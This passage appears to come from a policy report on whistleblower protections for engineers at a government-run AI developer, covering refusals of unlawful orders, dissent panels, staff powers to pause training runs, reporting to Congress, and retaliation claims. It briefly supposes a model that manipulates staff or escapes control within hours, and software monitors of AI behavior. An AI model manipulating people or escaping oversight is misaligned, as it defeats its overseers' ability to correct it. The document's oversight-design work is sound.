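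Troops would need a separate provision because military law governs their refusals. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) considers it dangerous for troops to refuse even an unlawful order, and in February 2026 it asked Congress to clarify how the government handles such disputes.

### Refusals that turn out to be mistaken

The right-to-disobey provision probably protects only employees who interpret the law correctly. Congress could extend it to any order that the employee "reasonably believes" would require a violation, the standard that already applies to reports. An engineer who has an afternoon to interpret the tax code would then be protected even if a reasonable interpretation turned out to be wrong.

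Neither of the main bills does this. The Senate's contractor bill repeats the present wording, and the federal bill on AI whistleblowers has no clause on refusing orders.

Congress may have good reason to hesitate, because a mistaken refusal can do harm. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals' computers, and a superior orders an engineer to stop the model from refusing hacking requests so that defenders can use it within the hour. The engineer reasonably but wrongly believes the order is illegal and refuses. A right to refuse would protect the engineer even if the attack continued as a result.

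A compromise would protect an employee who refused an order in the reasonable but mistaken belief that it was unlawful, but only if the employee immediately identified the law at issue, continued with other work and accepted a prompt written ruling from a designated lawyer. In an emergency, a superior could certify in writing that lives were at risk, and the employee would then have to do the work or hand it over to someone else. Neither the ruling nor the certificate should require anyone to commit a crime.

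Officials might be tempted to call everything an emergency. Sending each certificate to an inspector general and a congressional committee would discourage this, though it would not stop the work. The statute would also need to state that the Attorney General's opinions do not bind the lawyer, because otherwise the lawyer's ruling would offer little protection.

### Settling disputes and pausing the work

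Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel, an official procedure through which technical staff can object to unsafe practices. The channel would have to resolve disagreements, whereas those at some agencies only inform leaders of them. It would be modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection. Ideally, the panelists have relevant expertise and are outside the employee's chain of command. At an AI developer, they might come from the internal audit team, and the employee could appeal their decision.

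The objector could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case. This would work best for a concern that many people might have raised, such as a weak safety test. If only four people knew about the tax-records order, using a surrogate would do little to hide who had objected.

A technical panel is better suited to deciding whether a safeguard works than whether a surveillance program is lawful. It could still help an engineer who is told to remove a model's refusals, by making the superior explain who would use the changed model and what records would remain. The statute would have to protect people who bring concerns to the panel, because the Office of Special Counsel has called their coverage under current law "untested." Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends naming dissent channels in the laws for both federal employees and contractors.

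Another of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. The employee would contact a designated colleague, who would carry out the pause. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the employee would have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams. Continuing the pause would require approval at increasingly senior levels and finally a decision by the project's board.

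Factories already give workers this kind of power. Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a safety or quality problem.

Some pauses would be false alarms. If 500 people have this authority and each wrongly uses it once every five years, there would be 100 mistaken pauses a year. Assuming none overlap, the developer would lose a little over 1 percent of the year if each pause lasts an hour, and more than a quarter if each lasts a day. The time limit therefore matters more than how many people can start a pause.

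A spy, or an employee who opposed the project, could also abuse the power to order an immediate pause. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests instead letting staff request a pause, which the compliance or risk team must consider quickly. This would guard better against sabotage but take longer if a model were escaping control. Hastings-Woodhouse leans toward giving everyone immediate authority, partly because nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours, but calls the fastest scenarios speculative.

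The proposal covers dangerous models, but Congress could extend it to unlawful uses. An engineer could then pause the fine-tuning on tax records for an hour while alerting an inspector general. Because a court would need more than an hour, the statute could let the inspector general extend the pause for three days. Inspectors general have no such power now, and a president could fire one who used it.

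### Which risks staff may report

For federal employees, a reported danger must be "substantial and specific," which is hard to show when nobody can estimate its probability. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect disclosures that a person reasonably believes would make a catastrophic incident less likely. A tester who thought a model had a 2 percent chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack could probably meet the proposed standard.

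The standard is very loose, though, because someone who thought the whole project reckless could reasonably believe that publishing its secrets would reduce the chance of catastrophe. The statute could limit this problem by applying the looser standard only to reports to inspectors general, the dissent panel and Congress, and keeping the stricter one for disclosures to the press.

The standard also leaves out serious misuse that would not cause a catastrophe, such as ranking the president's critics. For this, the drafter could list events that staff may always report without proving that they are dangerous or illegal:

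- switching off or deleting a model's logs
- removing its refusals on domestic surveillance requests
- training it on tax, medical or voter records
- releasing it after it has failed a required safety test

A list would help an engineer who is told to remove refusals and cannot learn why. But it would become outdated, and officials could design a project to avoid its exact terms, so it should supplement the general categories.

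Congress could also make some of these acts unlawful. Forethought recommends requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and designating them as federal records. Obeying an order to switch off logging would then usually violate the law, and the right-to-disobey provision would protect an ordinary civil servant who refused.

### Who receives reports

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best evidence on where whistleblowers take their reports. Its 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and 43 percent concern government bodies. Beri and Baker used news reports, interviews and academic work to record details of each case, such as why the whistleblower acted and what happened to them.

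Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information). Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 percent, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

These figures describe only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. They leave out people whose reports failed and people who kept quiet. Even for the lists themselves, a sample of 30 cases gives the retaliation rate a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and note that other research has also found whistleblowers turning to outsiders over time.

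If that pattern holds, a statute that offers only internal channels will not prevent leaks for long, because staff who get no answer may go to the press. Allowing them to report to an outside recipient who can handle classified information could reduce leaks.

Congress is the obvious body to receive disclosures, and Forethought wants national security staff to be able to speak to it. The statute could name the committees that oversee the developer and let staff contact any of their members, or designated aides with clearances, without the agency head's permission. It should provide a secure place to meet and state that disclosures made there are lawful. Under such a statute, the complainant of April 2025 would not have had to wait for directions from the Director of National Intelligence.

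Each additional person who can receive reports is another possible source of leaks, and some secrets about a frontier model could help a foreign government copy it. A short list of trained congressional aides would limit that risk. But the executive branch generally grants aides their clearances and could delay or refuse them, so members of Congress should always be able to receive reports themselves.

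Beri and Baker also recommend an anonymous reporting platform and an office that advises people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. The office would be especially useful in secret work, where an engineer may be unable to describe the problem to a private lawyer. It would need lawyers who hold security clearances and represent the employee.

They also recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 percent that financial regulators pay. This fits government badly, because a federal developer that broke the law would usually pay no fine to share. Congress could offer fixed awards instead, but these might make it easier to portray a whistleblower as greedy.

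For sudden dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could warn leaders that a model was escaping control. If the president had ordered the misuse of a model, the warning would have to go to Congress as well.

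Software could supplement reports from people. Forethought proposes that it flag suspicious AI behavior to an oversight body, such as a special court or a congressional committee. Such monitoring would matter more as AI agents replaced engineers, but it would fail if officials could switch off the software or choose what it looked for.

### Who decides retaliation claims

POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* proposes letting reclassified staff take retaliation claims directly to a federal court and ask for a jury. POGO argues that without this option, they depend on the agency they are accusing.

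The case for letting federal employees take their claims to court is stronger now that the president can probably fire members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, because the president cannot fire federal judges. There is precedent for this, since contractor staff can already go to court after the agency has had time to act.

However, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and many employees would still prefer a free complaint to OSC, so the statute could offer both. Congress might also worry about overloading the courts, since a recent bill to let whistleblowers go to court when the Board took too long failed in the Senate, but a right limited to one developer's staff would add few cases.

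Classified evidence is a bigger obstacle. An ordinary jury could not see it, and the government might claim that even a closed hearing would expose state secrets. The statute could have a judge decide these cases without a jury, using documents that lawyers with security clearances on both sides had seen. A judge might still dismiss a case that could not proceed without revealing a secret.

The statute should mention security clearances explicitly. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court said that courts are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Congress could let a judge decide whether an agency revoked a clearance as punishment and, if so, award pay and damages. The judge could not restore access, so the executive branch would still decide whom to trust with secrets.

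### Deadlines and interim reinstatement

Reinstatement after two years does little to help an engineer with a mortgage, and by then the ranking of critics would be long finished. The statute could suspend a dismissal automatically when an employee files a plausible retaliation claim. The agency would then have to persuade a judge, within perhaps ten days, that the dismissal should take effect.

Some of the people protected would be incompetent or dangerous. An employee who had tried to copy the model's weights, for example, might file a claim the next morning. The employee should therefore stay on the payroll, but the agency should be able to suspend their access to the model while the judge reviews the evidence. The drawback is that an official could still sideline an employee who had refused an order for ten days.

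Deadlines need consequences, because agency heads can otherwise miss them without penalty, as the homeland security secretary did in confirmed retaliation cases. A statute could provide that if an agency head does not answer in time, the employee is temporarily reinstated. An agency could avoid reinstating anyone by rejecting every claim on the last day, but a rejection would at least let the employee go to court.

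### What private staff would lose or gain

The main federal proposal for private companies is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law involving AI, a security flaw that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Justice Department or any member of Congress.

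A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the worker could sue and would have a right to a jury trial. A worker who won would be reinstated with double back pay. The bill's complaint procedure comes from the law for airline whistleblowers, which lets the department order temporary reinstatement while the employer contests its findings.

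Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its supporters include 22 whistleblower and AI groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action on the bill by June 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text that month as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

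The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. POGO reported in September that the Senate's version had failed to reach the floor, where senators could have voted on amendments. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared separate House and Senate committee versions. Without a floor debate, the AI amendment would depend on the negotiators who combine the two versions.

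California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the largest developers but protects fewer reports. It applies to staff who work on the most serious safety risks. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a safety disclosure qualifies only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Congress could override state rules like this one, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal to do so for three years.

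The table compares staff at a California company with ordinary civil servants. The middle column assumes that Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Question | California company now | California company under the federal bill | Ordinary civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff refuse an order to break the law? | Yes, under state law | Yes, but still only under state law | Yes, under the right-to-disobey provision |
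| Can they report a danger if no law has been broken? | In limited cases, mainly catastrophic risks | Yes, including dangers to national security | Yes, if the danger is to public health or safety |
| Can a jury hear a retaliation claim? | Generally yes, in state court | Yes, in federal court after 180 days without a decision | No |

If an AI company became a federal agency, its staff would lose their state protections, because a state generally cannot regulate how the federal government treats its own employees. The bill's new federal protections probably would not cover them either. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce and does not mention federal agencies, and courts usually presume that "person" does not include the government. To cover a government AI developer, the bill would have to say so explicitly.

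Staff who became ordinary civil servants would gain access to OSC and a federal right to refuse unlawful orders. They would also have less to fear from secrecy agreements, because federal law already limits agreements that stop employees from reporting wrongdoing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which later backed down. A takeover statute should cancel any such promises that staff had made to the old company.

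These gains would disappear if the new agency belonged to the intelligence community or the president reclassified the jobs. A safety researcher could then lose some rights within days while still working in the same building.

### The president's constitutional authority

A president could object that many of these ideas take control of the executive branch away from the one person voters elected to run it. The objection is weakest against a ban on punishing ordinary employees. According to the Congressional Research Service, even the rule that created Schedule Policy/Career distinguishes employees from constitutional officers in its argument that Congress has little power to protect officers from the president.

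The objection is much stronger against the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, which would have binding authority over new models. The proposal predates the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president could now probably fire the board's members, so the board would be a useful check on rash managers but a poor one on the president. An employee with the final say over a model's release might count as an officer too. An employee with the power to pause work for an hour is less likely to count as one.

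Letting the president overrule a pause also makes practical sense, because the president is accountable in a real emergency. The statute could require the president to do this personally and in writing, and to send Congress a copy the same day. It should also say that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. Otherwise, a successful challenge to the pause power could also remove staff's protection against retaliation.

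### A checklist for the tax-records order

A drafter could test a bill by asking what it would do for an engineer who is told to train a model on tax records and switch off its logs.

| Does the bill... | Effect on the tax-records order |
|---|---|
| Protect everyone who works on the model? | Officials cannot get around the engineer by asking an unprotected contractor |
| Protect a reasonable but mistaken refusal? | The engineer can refuse without first ruling out every exception in the tax code |
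| Require logging by law? | The order to switch off the logs is unlawful in itself |
| Let staff contact Congress without permission? | A committee can hear of the order on March 4, even if the project is secret |
| Let someone pause the work? | The ranking does not exist before an inspector general has looked at the order |
| Suspend a disputed dismissal? | The engineer is still on the payroll after March 20, though perhaps without access to the model |
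| Let a federal court decide? | The final ruling comes from a judge whom the president cannot fire |
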